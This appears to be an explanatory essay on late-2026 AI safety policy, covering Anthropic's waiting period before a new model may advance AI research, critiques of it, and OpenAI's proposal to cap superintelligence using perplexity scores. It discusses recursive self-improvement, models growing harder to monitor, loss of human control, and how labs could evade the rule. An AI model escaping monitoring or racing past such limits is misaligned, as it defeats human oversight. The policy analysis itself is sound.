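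In autumn 2026, AI companies copied one another's safety practices, but only in part. After Anthropic offered access to embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised to match it and then delivered something narrower. In November, OpenAI published a sensitive measure of its progress, and Microsoft followed within days, but Anthropic had not. The company that starts a practice therefore need not be the one that talks most about a race to the top. Neither example required a rival to slow down. A stronger test would be whether rivals copy a costly delay, and there is no clear case of that yet.

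### A waiting period before AI improves AI

The second essay calls for a law with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit is the newest idea. After training a significantly stronger model, a developer would have to wait before using it in research to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

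Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may lengthen it. During those two weeks, staff can use the new model for safety research, such as looking for security flaws or studying alignment, but not to design a better training method for its successor.

The wait delays the new model's successor by less than the wait's full length, because older models can keep helping with research. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of *w* days, the lab uses the old model to do work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new one. The successor therefore arrives *w* − *w*/*s* days later than it would have without the wait, as long as the lab can't finish building it with the old model during the wait.

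| Waiting period | New model speeds research up 1.2 times | 2 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days' delay | 7 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 10 days' delay | 30 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 15 days' delay | 45 days | 81 days |

One advantage of the wait as a speed limit is that it hardly slows a lab whose models contribute little to research, and slows a lab most when each model is a great improvement on the last, which is when the process could run out of control. If every generation needed the help of the one before, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four.

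In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He thinks Anthropic's course is likely to end in human extinction. He assumes, generously, that six more generations of Claude separate full recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and that all progress stops during each wait. Anthropic's rule would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days. If older models continue the work during each wait and each new model doubles the speed, the rule would add only 42 days.

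Under Häggström's assumptions, the legal wait that Amodei recommends would add 360 to 540 days, about the extra year that Amodei hoped for in September. The voluntary wait would add less than a quarter of that. Häggström is therefore right about the number, but the criticism does not address the mechanism. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step, and even a short trial could show how hard it is to keep a new model out of capabilities research.

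It may be quite hard to separate safety research from research that advances the frontier. A tool that finds faults in training code makes the next model both safer and cheaper to train, so somebody has to decide which kind of research it is. According to Tech Trenches, the essay says an evaluator could judge this, but does not say that anyone will inspect the records of how Anthropic uses a model during the 14 days. METR's six embedded evaluators may have enough access to do so, and publishing what they found would mostly answer the objection. A lab could also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as advancing the frontier.

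Häggström also rejects Amodei's reason for not voluntarily waiting 60 to 90 days, which is that competitors have not agreed to do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports the position known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against that position, and thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had replied to Alexander.

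A defender of Amodei in the LessWrong thread put the case for continuing into numbers. Suppose that things go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic leads and 60% if another company does. Stopping alone would then raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the possibility that stopping would persuade others to stop. If a general halt were completely safe, and *q* is the chance that Anthropic's example would bring one about, stopping is the better choice when

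*q* × 100% + (1 − *q*) × 60% > 80%

which means that *q* must be above one-half. Few people would give the example such good odds. But if rivals would manage 75% instead of 60%, *q* need only be above one-fifth. Much of the disagreement therefore turns on how much safer Anthropic is than the company that would replace it.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Every developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability,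 because models have become harder to monitor as they improved.

OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. It asks every frontier lab to agree that never building superintelligence would be better than building it in a way that gives up human control. In the statement, OpenAI sets no figure or date for the limit and names no body to enforce it. It also leaves open who would decide that the limit had been reached, as it did with its 2018 charter promise to stop competing with a safer rival.

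The idea is close to Conjecture's from 2023, since both would delay gains in capability until researchers understood their systems better. But Conjecture wanted to stay within the human range and avoid opaque methods where it could. OpenAI would let its systems exceed human abilities by an agreed amount and build them with much the same opaque methods as before.

The two also differ on whom the limit would bind. Conjecture set a limit for its own systems, whereas OpenAI, which leads the industry or comes close to it, wants one that applies to everyone. OpenAI's proposal is therefore more practical if others agree, but it would have almost no effect if they don't. Leahy's warning that a few changed variables could push an emulation past the safe range also applies here. If a system is safe only below a certain level, its limit has to hold every time somebody has a reason to raise it.

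### Measuring intelligence by perplexity

To set a common limit, labs need to measure their models in the same way. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token in text it has not seen before. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

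Suppose a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. The perplexity is e to the power 1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.39 in this example and 0 for a perfect predictor.

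The third column below converts his figures, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
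| A model tested on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results, in quick succession |
| A range not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further major abilities, which Pachocki cannot predict |

Pachocki bases his argument for a limit on what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had given its models unsolved problems for more than a year, but they began solving one after another only when it upgraded to the model that scored 0.76. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Better predictors would then find ways to make still better predictors, too quickly for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. He wants developers to commit not to pass an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by finding a successor to the programs that read a model's chain of thought.

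A lab can track the measure during pretraining, before the model has any tools it could use to do harm. The measure also saturates more slowly than ordinary tests, which have to be made harder every year. Pachocki himself names four difficulties with it.

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Predicting tokens is not a task that anyone cares about, and a score does not reveal which abilities will come with it.
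- Pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Reasoning step by step improves a model's abilities greatly without changing its perplexity.
- No model can reach zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor lies. Near the floor, a small fall in the score could mean a large gain in intelligence.

The third difficulty is the most serious for a safety limit. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from reasoning and later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, which is probably why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

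It is hard to choose a number for the limit because the floor is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, GPT-3.5 was 0.39 above it, and the fall to GPT-4's score removed about a fifth of that distance. A model at 0.70 would be only 0.10 above the floor, so a fall to 0.68 would also remove a fifth of the remaining distance. That drop of 0.02 would represent as much progress as the earlier drop of about 0.08. A negotiator who did not know this could concede a great deal by moving the limit slightly.

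Comparing labs is partly a matter of trust, because Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which competitors cannot see. Microsoft has access to the test data and splits text into the same tokens as OpenAI, so it could publish a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, thinks other labs may need to measure per byte of text, which does not depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to Google DeepMind researchers, a low score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate.

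Perplexity also compares models with one another, while OpenAI's principle concerns the gap between models' abilities and people's. Somebody would still have to decide what score is too far above human ability. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Pachocki also did not specify the monitoring milestone or say who would verify that a lab had reached it.

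Publishing the figures was still useful because it gave competitors some idea of OpenAI's position and showed outsiders how steeply its pretraining improved during 2026. Pachocki attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to AI, though he says AI already contributed meaningful parts of the newest models' design. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would publish theirs too. thezvi asked Anthropic to do so but acknowledged a legal obstacle. The company is in the quiet period after its listing until 14 December. Securities law restricts what it can publish during that time, and investors might ask why any new figure had been missing from the prospectus. The training delay was easier to announce because the prospectus had already mentioned it. Anthropic will have less of an excuse for withholding its figures after 14 December.

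### What other developers did

Google kept releasing models, launching four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic and OpenAI therefore risked falling behind Google by waiting. The releases don't show that Google was careless, because a company can take precautions without announcing a pause.

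Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Neither xAI nor the leading Chinese developers appear to have announced a comparable pause.

Smaller companies have a different objection. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's plan the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argued that it relies on officials whom nobody has made trustworthy, and that rules written with the largest labs will keep newcomers out. Amodei's proposed law would exempt most start-ups because it would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. But a start-up trying to reach the frontier would bear the cost of evaluators, government tests and a wait of up to 90 days with far less money than Anthropic has. A newcomer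 with a sufficiently dangerous model would still have to wait, because exempting small companies would let the least prepared developer go fastest.
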